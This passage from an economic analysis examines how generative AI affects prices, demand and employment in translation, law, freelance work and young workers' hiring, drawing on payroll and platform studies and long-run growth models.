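Machine translation comes much closer to a complete service than image-reading AI does. A hospital can't treat a patient based only on a list of suspicious spots, but someone who receives an email in Portuguese can read the machine translation and reply. Free translation tools can therefore greatly increase the amount of translated text without creating any work for translators. Courts and some public offices require a qualified person to certify a translation, but most business and private texts have no such requirement.

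Customers who still want a person often ask for post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft for a lower rate per word. Suppose a translator handles 500 words an hour at 10 cents a word, earning $50 an hour. If post-editing pays 5 cents a word and the translator can handle 800 words an hour, hourly earnings fall to $40. Customers now pay half as much per word and would have to order 60% more words to keep the translator fully employed, which requires a demand elasticity of only about 0.7. The usual threshold of 1 applies when hourly pay stays the same, but here the translator absorbs part of the price cut. Total hours could therefore hold steady while hourly pay fell.

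Post-editing can still be difficult, because a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is easy to miss and finding it requires a good knowledge of both languages. Customers may pay well for this skill in legal or medical texts. If they only want awkward phrases smoothed out, many more people can do the job. Rates per word don't distinguish these cases because they leave out how long the work takes. A useful comparison would cover hourly earnings, errors and the qualifications of the people hired.

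The Upwork data assembled by Chin and colleagues offer limited evidence about the volume of translation work. Translation was not among the 15 categories whose share of job postings rose most between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, or the 15 whose share fell most. Its share therefore fell by at most 0.09 percentage points or rose by at most 0.04, though a change of that size could still be noticeable in a small category. The comparison also starts long after machine translation became common, so it would miss any earlier losses. It doesn't show how many translators there are or what they earn.

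### Law before and after generative AI

In a lawsuit, each side has to find and hand over relevant documents. Before generative AI, software had already taken over much of the searching that junior staff used to do by hand. Bessen notes that employment of paralegals, who do much of the work on documents, rose as this software boomed, but he gives no figures for the increase.

The cause is also uncertain, because companies were storing far more emails and files. Suppose the documents in a typical case grow from 10,000 to 100,000 while software makes each one five times as fast to review. Paralegals' hours then double. If the extra documents would have existed anyway, the software reduced the work by 80% compared with searching them all by hand. But without the software, courts might not have required such a large search. The paralegals' history supports the Jevons argument only to the extent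 that cheaper searching led lawyers and judges to ask for more of it.

Law firms' hourly rates have risen and their clients have complained since generative AI arrived, but this doesn't show whether a finished piece of work costs less. To find out, researchers would need to track the fee for a standard job, such as a lease or an uncontested divorce, at firms that adopted AI at different times.

Demand for legal work seems strong. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the share of Upwork postings rose by 0.49 percentage points for corporate and contract law and by 0.41 for international and immigration law, two of the five largest gains. Chin and colleagues do not say how many of these clients wanted a lawyer to check a document written by AI. Such requests would be direct evidence of the harder work that the Jevons argument predicts. Changes in immigration policy could also have raised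 demand.

Even if AI makes it cheap to bring a case, courts may not have enough judges' time to hear more of them. Cheaper filings would then lengthen the queue before they added much work at trial. Filings, completed cases and lawyers' hours can therefore move in different directions, so a rise in filings alone would be weak evidence of more legal work.

Hiring matters most for beginners. Angelo warns that the legal profession could end up with more lawyers but fewer associates at law firms. He also points out that Slok attributes falling youth unemployment to young people starting companies, which is not evidence about whether law firms are hiring.

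### Freelance work

Changes in demand show up quickly on freelance platforms because clients post each project separately. For the report on rebundling, Chin and colleagues compared about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories of work fitted simple substitution, with their share of postings falling where people used ChatGPT heavily and rising where they used it little. The other 20 categories went the opposite way, so heavy use of AI does not always reduce demand for freelancers.

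Content writing fitted the substitution pattern. It made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations but 1.3% of recent Upwork postings, and its postings fell more than twice as fast as total postings. People may well be producing more blog posts and product descriptions than before, but they write many of them with ChatGPT instead of hiring someone.

That comparison also implies that total postings fell, which would make the gains in other categories smaller than they appear. Video and animation's share of postings grew by about a third. If total postings fell by a quarter, the number of video and animation postings stayed about the same (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). The report gives changes in shares but not the totals needed to calculate changes in the number of postings.

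It is also unclear whether low-value postings vanished, because Chin and colleagues did not track postings by budget. They cite earlier Upwork research in which small, separate tasks done with AI became more common but paid less, while demand grew for more complex services, such as reviewing and correcting AI output. Low-value work may therefore have changed in content and come to pay less without disappearing.

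AI-related projects include slightly more tasks than other postings and take much more working time. They average 3.35 tasks, compared with 3.19 for other postings, and clients more often ask for three or four tasks but not for five or more. Among hourly contracts in the same category and month, freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days on AI-related projects, while the posted hourly rate was only 1.5% higher. The 52% higher budgets on fixed-price projects therefore probably pay mostly for more work, with little change in the value of an hour.

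Chin and colleagues compare this to the rebound effect in energy, since cheaper production may encourage clients to attempt more ambitious projects. That is plausible, but the extra hours and higher budgets may only reflect which clients ask for AI skills. Total hours also may not have risen, because a 29% drop in the number of contracts would cancel out the 41% increase in hours per contract.

The report does not follow individual freelancers, so it can't show whether those who lost small jobs won the larger ones. Earlier studies that Chin and colleagues summarise suggest that many did not find this move easy. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in categories more exposed to generative AI lost both work and earnings. Yiu and colleagues (2026) found that exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, but that specialised experience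 could hold them back. These bids may not all have succeeded, since a copywriter who has never edited a film, for example, is unlikely to win a video project. To find out, researchers would need to track the same people's contracts and earnings before and after AI, including those who left the platform.

### What separates the cases

On the five measures, radiology has by far the fullest record. A dash marks a measure with no usable figure:

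| | Radiology | Translation | Law | Upwork freelancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Medicare fee multiplier down 3.4% in 2024 | – | Hourly rates up; price of finished work unclear | Hourly rates 1.5% higher for AI-related work |
| Quantity bought | UK demand for CT and MRI up 8% in 2024 | Share of Upwork postings changed by less than 0.1 points | Legal work gained share on Upwork | Content writing down; video gained share |
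| Workers | US radiologists up 17.3%, 2014–2023 | – | Paralegals increased before generative AI | Less work in exposed categories |
| Pay | Up 9% in 2025 | – | – | Lower earnings in exposed categories |
| Mix of tasks | No documented shift to harder cases | – | – | 3.35 tasks in AI-related postings, 3.19 in others |

Radiology and law both have large unmet needs, but a need creates jobs only when someone pays to meet it. British hospitals froze hiring during a shortage, and many people with legal problems couldn't afford a lawyer even at a much lower price. Legal responsibility also keeps people involved in both fields, but it protects radiologists more than lawyers, because a hospital cannot be paid for a scan unless a physician has read it, while a small business can sign a contract without a lawyer reviewing it.

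The saving from AI tends to reach buyers most fully where the least human work remains. Someone who translates an email or writes a blog post with AI gets almost the whole saving because nobody else has to be paid, but the extra output needs no translator or writer. In radiology and much of law, people still have to do part of the work, so extra output creates jobs, but fixed fees and hourly billing can keep the saving from reaching buyers. The Jevons argument needs both a lower price and work that AI can't finish alone. A law firm that offered small businesses a lawyer-checked contract for a low fixed fee would meet both conditions, if enough of them bought one.

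## Total employment and young workers in AI-exposed jobs

If the law office halves its fee and gets twice as many orders, total hours stay at 1,000, but drafting falls from 600 hours to 200. If junior lawyers do the drafting and senior lawyers do the rest, the juniors lose two-thirds of their work while the seniors' work doubles. The office can adjust without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners as its junior lawyers move up or leave. Total employment in a profession can therefore stay stable while the profession becomes harder to enter.

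### A 19% gap among young American workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such differences in the records of ADP, a US payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each task. Employment changed as follows between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026:

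| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

Young workers' employment was at 89% of its starting level in the more exposed jobs and 110% in the less exposed jobs. The first figure is 19% below the second, compared with 15% a year earlier. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs fell by only 11%, and about half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

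The fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs is hard to see in total employment because the group is small. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and in 2022, 57% of them had jobs in the two fifths most exposed to AI. An 11% fall in their employment in those jobs lowers total employment by at most 0.6%, which is small compared with 6% growth in the total.

Firms reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Departures also fell, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so layoffs do not explain the gap.

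Employment growth also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether Claude performs a task for the user or helps the user perform it. In occupations where the share of conversations in which Claude performed the task was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. A higher share of helping conversations had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with 2.4 points more growth among workers aged 41–49. This fits the idea that AI replaces junior workers and complements senior ones, although users of one company's AI may not represent everyone in an occupation.

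### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Education may explain part of this gap, because exposed jobs employ more graduates and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 9 points, and nothing else they tested weakened the result as much. In a second sample, the adjusted gap was 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

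The adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks. Exposed jobs that employ few graduates also lost young workers, so problems with graduates' education can't explain the whole gap.

The pandemic complicates the timing. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards and took young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs below its pre-pandemic level. Employers who had overhired could have kept cutting for a while, but that explains less well why the gap was still growing in 2026.

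Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed the result. However, that measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it is a weak test for office jobs. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the payroll data, where adjusting for remote work reduced the difference only from 18 points to 15.

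A more serious doubt is whether the gap is as large outside this sample. For 2022–2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The table shows how much faster or slower young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed:

| Sector | ADP payrolls | Household survey |
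|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources match closely for the office industries where AI has spread fastest, but the survey shows no clear gap across the whole economy. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The ADP sample also includes few firms with under ten employees, so if graduates who would once have joined large companies join start-ups instead, the payroll data can show fewer young workers even though just as many are employed nationally.

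### France, Canada and Sweden

French employers have also hired fewer young people in exposed jobs. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) combines hiring records with the central bank's survey of firms' use of AI. Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The most exposed group includes translators, journalists and financial analysts. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the difference shrinks with age.

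Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This is partly because departures also fell, by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Suppose a firm with 100 young permanent employees normally hires 30 a year and loses 30. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, it hires 21.6 people and loses 23.1. Its young workforce shrinks by only 1.5 people in a year, but it hires 8.4 fewer people than before.

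The fall in departures may result from weak hiring, since people are less likely to quit when they can't find another job. Le Monde Informatique reports a shortfall of about 75,000 permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations. Assuming that figure represents the full 28% fall, employers would have made about 55,000 of those hires if hiring had fallen only as much as in the least exposed occupations.

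The link with AI is weaker in Canada. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* points to other economic factors, such as trade disputes and low consumer confidence in the second half of 2025. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers hold the professional jobs that AI is most likely to change. Overall youth unemployment fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026 (Business Data Lab, 2026), while AI kept improving.

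An earlier Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette caution that some of the trends began before generative AI and that trade tensions with the United States and rapid population change may explain others.

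These results don't rule out an effect on a smaller group. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work since 2019, relative to people in less exposed ones. Job losses and resignations stayed about equal in the two groups. This comparison calls for caution because it includes three years before ChatGPT. Signal49 reports that almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI saw no change in employment, but that hiring for jobs with a lot of coding fell sharply.

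Swedish results resemble the French ones. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, writing in ProMarket, found little evidence that AI had reduced the total number of jobs, but found that it had slowed hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations that employ many young women. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that employment among older workers rose at the same time, and attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

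### Junior and senior staff at firms that adopt AI

Comparisons between occupations can't show whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer junior workers. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment continued to rise.

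This matches the contract example and Gans's prediction that a top job can survive while the less expert job below it disappears. But a firm that recruits AI specialists may already have planned to rely on a smaller, more senior staff. The method also misses firms that bought an AI subscription without advertising for specialists. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot is better evidence of cause, because contract dates influenced when firms adopted the tool. That study also found a large fall in hiring of junior software engineers.

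As with the silk factories of Fukui, results from firms that adopt AI can't show what happened across the industry. Other firms may hire the beginners that adopters turn away, or they may lose customers to adopters and hire fewer beginners themselves.

### If routine work is how people learn

A firm that hires a beginner gets routine work now and may get an expert later. Suppose a trainee lawyer costs a firm $90,000 a year in pay and supervision, and each year drafts contracts that would otherwise cost $80,000. The net cost of three years of training is $30,000. If AI can produce the same drafts for $20,000 a year, that net cost rises to $210,000.

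If the office tried to recover this money by paying the lawyer less than the going rate after training, a rival that trains nobody could hire the lawyer away at the full rate. Each office may therefore prefer that other offices train lawyers, even if it will need experienced ones in ten years.

Trainees could pay for their own training by accepting lower wages, but they would need to be able to afford it and to trust the employer to train them. Althoff and Reichardt assume in their model that a worker can't enforce a promise of instructive tasks, so the firm assigns whatever work is most profitable now. A trainee who accepted low pay to learn might therefore get work that taught very little.

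Hiring fewer beginners would reduce the number of experts only after a delay. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, and each year 40 retire and 40 trainees finish five years of training. If it starts taking on only 32 trainees a year, it still has 1,000 experts five years later. The number then falls by eight a year, to 920 after another ten years. Experts' pay might rise during that time because too few people were trained, even though clients want no more expert work than before. That rise would look like evidence that harder work becomes more valuable.

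It is too early to observe such a shortage, because someone who failed to get a first job in 2023 would otherwise have only about three years' experience today. Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They rated occupations by how much they rely on knowledge from formal education and how much on knowledge from practice. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on practice, which young people can't easily get without a first job. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on formal knowledge, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education.

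AI may also make training cheaper by helping people learn faster, as it appeared to do for new customer service agents in the experiment that Autor and Thompson discuss. If it halved the lawyer's training to 18 months, the office's net cost would fall from $210,000 to $105,000. That is still more than three times the $30,000 that training cost before AI. To bring the cost back to that level, AI would have to shorten the training to about five months. The trainee would also have to learn to judge a contract, which is different from producing a good one with AI's help.

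Employers could find other ways to teach junior workers. A junior lawyer could compare AI drafts with a partner's corrections, or handle small contracts that clients couldn't afford before. Schools could offer more practice with realistic cases. A shortage of experts would also raise their pay, which would give people more reason to invest in their own training.

### Employment figures without prices or sales

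Most of these studies measure employment, hiring and sometimes pay, but not the prices and sales needed to detect a Jevons effect. A law firm with fewer juniors and more seniors may be selling twice as many contracts at half the price, or the same number at the old price while its seniors work on an unrelated merger. Its payroll records would look the same in both cases.

If cheaper routine work greatly increased demand for harder work, employment of experienced workers should be growing faster in AI-exposed jobs than in other jobs. In ADP's American payroll data, it has kept pace but not pulled ahead. So far, the data show a clearer loss for beginners than gain for experienced workers. Base pay has not surged either, and among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs than in others. However, base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which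 matter most in many of these jobs, and wages often respond slowly.

AI's savings may still be too small to have much effect on prices. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, conducted between February and April 2026, about two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of those users, 31% had already seen productivity gains, so only about a fifth of all firms that size had. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) cites modest adoption as one reason studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

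According to Genre and Parpais, firms in the same survey expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, French customers will have little new reason to buy more, and the Jevons effect will be weak. But competition could lower prices more than the firms expect. Even if their prices stay level, their products will become cheaper in real terms if other prices rise, and better quality could attract customers without any price cut.

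Levie expects much of the new demand to come from small firms, which the ADP sample underrepresents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they included firms that entered or left the sample, but the sample may still contain too few new, small businesses to show this growth.

Bergeaud and colleagues already link French firms' answers about AI to their hiring records. Adding these firms' prices and sales would show whether those that hire fewer beginners are selling more work at lower prices or producing the same amount with fewer people.

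## If AI can do the harder work too

Even if records of prices and sales show that cheaper work brings in many more orders, employment rises only if people do part of the extra work. In the law office, AI took over most of the drafting but left four hours of judgement in every contract, so each new order still needed a lawyer. If AI can also check, negotiate and advise, a contract needs no human hours. Then, in Bessen's words, "there isn't any demand for humans", and the office needs no lawyers whether clients order 100 contracts or 100,000.

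People can miss out on new work long before that point. Suppose the office's 100 existing contracts still take five hours of a lawyer's time each, while 900 new customers accept contracts straight from the AI. The number of contracts sold rises tenfold, which looks like a large Jevons effect, but lawyers work only 500 hours, half as many as before AI.

Complete automation of an occupation used to be very rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as boarding-house keeper, disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service. But an occupation that lost 95% of its jobs would still count as surviving, and each machine of that period could do only a narrow range of tasks. Bessen expected that AI might eventually replace people completely in many more occupations.

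### Leontief's horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. He expected people to become less important in production, as horses had when farmers bought tractors.

New technology at first increased the demand for horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee report in their 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways were replacing stagecoaches. Trains carried more goods to more stations, and horses hauled them the rest of the way. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the short trips and the field work. By 1960 the country had about three million horses, although Americans travelled and shipped far more than in 1900. The sixty years of growth did not indicate that a decline was coming, because the growth depended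 on tasks that engines could not yet do.

Unlike horses, people can learn new work, own the machines and vote to tax them. Only learning new work protects jobs, while ownership and taxes protect incomes. Breeders also raised fewer horses when demand fell. The number of workers does not adjust like that, so a fall in demand for labour would lower wages or cause unemployment.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

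How hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether AI will leave it to them, though people who expect the remaining work to be harder usually mean harder in that sense. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A month earlier, about 10,000 of its AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Live Science reports a dispute over whether their method came from a mathematician's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Very few people could have found either proof, but AI cannot look after a class of five-year-olds alone, as millions of people can.

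Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Human sight and movement improved over millions of years of evolution, but people were never selected for solving equations, so machines overtake them at equations first. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build the pattern into their account of economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I* by assuming that firms tend to automate the tasks that take people the most labour. They think people will keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate deal or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Some of these tasks take years of training, while others take patience. If they are right, much of the remaining work would not earn the higher pay that expertise brings.

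Mathematics may also be unusually easy to automate because a computer can check a proof, which lets AI agents try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Nobody can check a negotiation this way, and a flaw in a contract may take years to appear. Work that is slow or expensive to verify may therefore stay with people longer than work that is difficult but easy to check.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. People did choose the two problems that OpenAI's models solved. But choosing a problem takes far less time than solving one, so this division of labour could leave work for only a few mathematicians.

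### When the last task goes

In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, automation can keep raising a worker's value until it eliminates the job. Once software does three of the four tasks in the analyst's report, the analyst can spend all four hours on the last one, and output rises from 1 unit to 4. If each unit is worth $100, the most the firm could pay the analyst for a report rises from $100 to $400, minus the cost of the software.

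The focus effect also makes the analyst harder to replace, because a machine now has to match what the analyst produces in four hours of undivided attention. If a machine eventually does that for $20 a report, the firm can get the same report without the analyst, so the most it would pay for those four hours falls from nearly $400 to $20.

Employers have a strong reason to automate that last task. Imas gives the example of a firm deciding whether to spend $10 million on automating one task in a job. Suppose the firm employs 100 people at $100,000 a year each, and the job has 20 equal tasks. Automating the first task saves at most 5% of their time, worth $500,000 a year, so the investment takes at least 20 years to pay off. If the other 19 tasks are already automated, automating the last one saves the whole $10 million wage bill and pays off in a year. One reader of Imas's essay concluded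 that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose their value.

Whether workers' pay changes suddenly or gradually depends on what limits automation. Restrepo (2025) considers two cases in *We Won't be Missed*. If firms lack the computing power to run a capable AI, they automate the last task only once doing so costs no more than the worker's wage, so pay changes gradually. If they have plenty of computing power but AI can't yet do the task, the worker earns a premium because only people can do it. That premium disappears when AI can do it too.

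In practice, AI may learn the last task in stages. A system that can handle 60% of negotiations one year and 90% two years later would shrink the job before ending it. Whether this happens gradually or all at once, rising pay is not evidence that a job is safe. Radiologists' pay, for example, could be rising because their remaining tasks are a bottleneck that AI can't yet remove.

### New tasks

The most common reply is that people will find new kinds of work, as they always have. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, calls the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the gain from lower costs the productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo add a third, the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks arise where people have an advantage over machines.

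They estimate that in the US between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and new tasks increased it by 0.47%, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, the reduction from displacement grew to about 0.70% a year, while the increase from new tasks fell to 0.35%. They inferred both effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries, so other causes of those changes could affect the figures.

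Job titles offer more direct evidence. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues tracked the titles that the US Census Bureau added to its index of occupations from 1940 onwards. About 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The researchers also matched patents to occupations and found that new titles tended to appear where inventions complemented an occupation's work, but not where inventions automated it. Automation therefore does not necessarily lead to new work. It also reduced demand for workers more after 1980 than before, while the boost to demand from complementary inventions did not grow.

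A new title can describe old work, so the 60% figure may overstate the change. Even at face value, it implies that the share of workers in old titles shrank by only about 1.2% a year, from 100% to 40% over 78 years. If AI took over 5% of people's work each year, new work arriving at that historical rate would replace less than a quarter of the loss. But AI may also speed up the creation of new work.

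A new task helps workers only if people do it better or more cheaply than machines. After 1940, people usually did new kinds of work first because nobody had yet built machines for them. A general-purpose AI, however, may be able to do a new office task as soon as someone thinks of it. For example, software companies recently created a lot of work checking AI's output, then gave much of it to AI reviewers within months.

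### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

People might keep working even if AI were better at everything. The argument for this comes from trade theory, where a country gains by specialising in what it does relatively well, even if its partner does everything better. Oks applies the argument to AI and says the question is whether people working with AI produce more than AI alone.

Suppose an hour on an AI chip can produce ten drafts or two client consultations, and an hour of a lawyer's time can produce one of either. The chip is faster at both, but each consultation it handles means five fewer drafts, compared with one fewer if the lawyer handles it. As long as chips are scarce, a law office gets more done if the lawyer does the consultations and the chip does the drafts.

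The lawyer keeps a job, but the price of chip time limits the lawyer's pay. An hour of the lawyer's consulting saves the office half an hour of chip time. If chip time costs $100 an hour, the office will pay the lawyer at most $50 an hour, because AI could do the same consultation for that price. If chip time falls to $20 an hour, the office will pay at most $10.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a consultation that AI can provide for $50 today would cost $3.85 in a year and 30 cents in two. Estimates vary widely with the test. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a 24.5-fold decline on one mathematics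 benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

A lower dollar ceiling would not necessarily make the lawyer poorer. If AI made everything else cheaper at the same pace, $3.85 would buy what $50 buys now. But housing and food depend partly on land and energy, which are unlikely to become 13 times cheaper in a year.

The ceiling also matters only for tasks where AI's cost is already close to a person's. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo's paper on long-run growth, points out that for many tasks AI would cost orders of magnitude more than a person. Suppose it costs 1,000 times as much. The gap closes in 2.7 years if AI's cost falls 13-fold a year, in about six years if it falls 3.2-fold a year, and in ten if it halves each year. Scarce computing could therefore protect some workers for years, but how long depends heavily on how fast AI's cost falls, which nobody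 can reliably predict.

Running a model is also only part of the cost of automation. Thompson and colleagues cite research on jobs that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if costs halved every year. A small bakery, for example, may never recover the price of a camera system that saves its bakers a few minutes of inspection a day. General-purpose AI weakens this protection for workers, because one model can serve many small businesses without each paying for its own.

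### Authority, trust and the human touch

Some work may stay with people because it matters who does it. Garicano argues in Silicon Continent that managers mainly settle conflicts. A construction contract may set a March deadline but not cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone has to decide, and the others have to accept the decision. People accept it more readily from someone whom the firm can dismiss and a court can question than from an AI agent, which has no reputation or job to lose.

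Garicano accepts that AI could in principle gain this standing, but notes that the supporting institutions, such as courts and professional licensing, took centuries to build. AI could gain it sooner than he suggests, because a company can accept liability for its AI as it does for a faulty machine. Firms may also need fewer managers as their workforces shrink. Garicano says much of managers' work comes from reconciling people with competing interests, and a firm with five employees and 500 AI agents has fewer such people. It would still have disputes with customers, suppliers and owners, but it might not need many managers to handle them.

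Demand for human company could support more jobs. Imas expects that as AI makes goods cheap and incomes rise, people will spend more on teaching, care, hospitality, craft and live performance, where the person is part of what they buy. Garicano cites an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel that measured how much more people pay for an item when others can't have it. This premium halved when a machine had made the item. The result suggests that people value human origin in itself, although paying more for a scarce object is different from paying for a human nurse every week.

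Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. Thompson and colleagues reply that in sport, human struggle is the point and no amount of computing can replace it. Both can be right about their own example, because a patient wants to get better and may accept any treatment that works, while a football fan wants to watch people play.

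These services also differ in how many people they employ. Millions can watch the same few players in a match, but a carer can look after only a few people at a time, so demand for human care would create many more jobs. Much of that work is demanding, but pay would rise only if demand grew faster than the number of people willing and able to do it, and former office workers looking for jobs would add to that number. Growth in care work could therefore keep total employment up without making the remaining work more expert or better paid.

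### Three models of long-run growth

Economic models of advanced AI predict very different wages, mainly because they differ in which tasks they assume will stay with people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines take over increasingly complex ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. The effect on wages depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

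Suppose the maximum task complexity that machines can handle doubles each year, and the share of human work above complexity x is 1/x. The share that machines can't do halves every year but never reaches zero, so people always have some work left. But if no human task is more complex than 1,000, machines can do everything after ten years.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages may rise forever in the first kind of world and collapse in the second. They can also fall well before full automation. If machines take over 90 of 100 tasks, all workers compete for the other ten. Wages recover only if investment in machines raises output enough to make those ten tasks much more valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the outcome as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and the accumulation of machines that complement the remaining work.

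Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality may be supplementary. If only people did a bottleneck task, the fixed number of workers would limit growth, so firms would eventually use AI for that task too, even if people had a comparative advantage in it.

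After that, people who compete with AI earn

wage = A × C

where A is what one unit of computing adds to output, and C is the computing needed to replace the worker at the most computing-intensive task they can do. People in supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than this, because otherwise firms would automate it. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy. Labour's share of income can be no larger than

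human computing ÷ (machine computing + human computing)

where human computing is the amount needed to replace all workers. As machine computing grows, this share approaches zero.

That limit could be far off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, so machine capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold to match them. The comparison is very rough, because AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

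Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. His proof compares full automation with an economy that has no computing, and it assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. But workers in such a zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to compete with the AI economy for both. Thompson and colleagues think it much less certain that workers would gain relative to today's partly automated economy. They also warn that very unequal ownership of AI could give its owners enough political power to change how society divides income.

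Jones and Tonetti start from weak links, which are bottleneck tasks on the scale of the whole economy. They calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The predicted gain in output depends heavily on σ, which is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI automates half of all paid human work, or about a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by less than 20%, because the other two-thirds of the economy limits the gain. Output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

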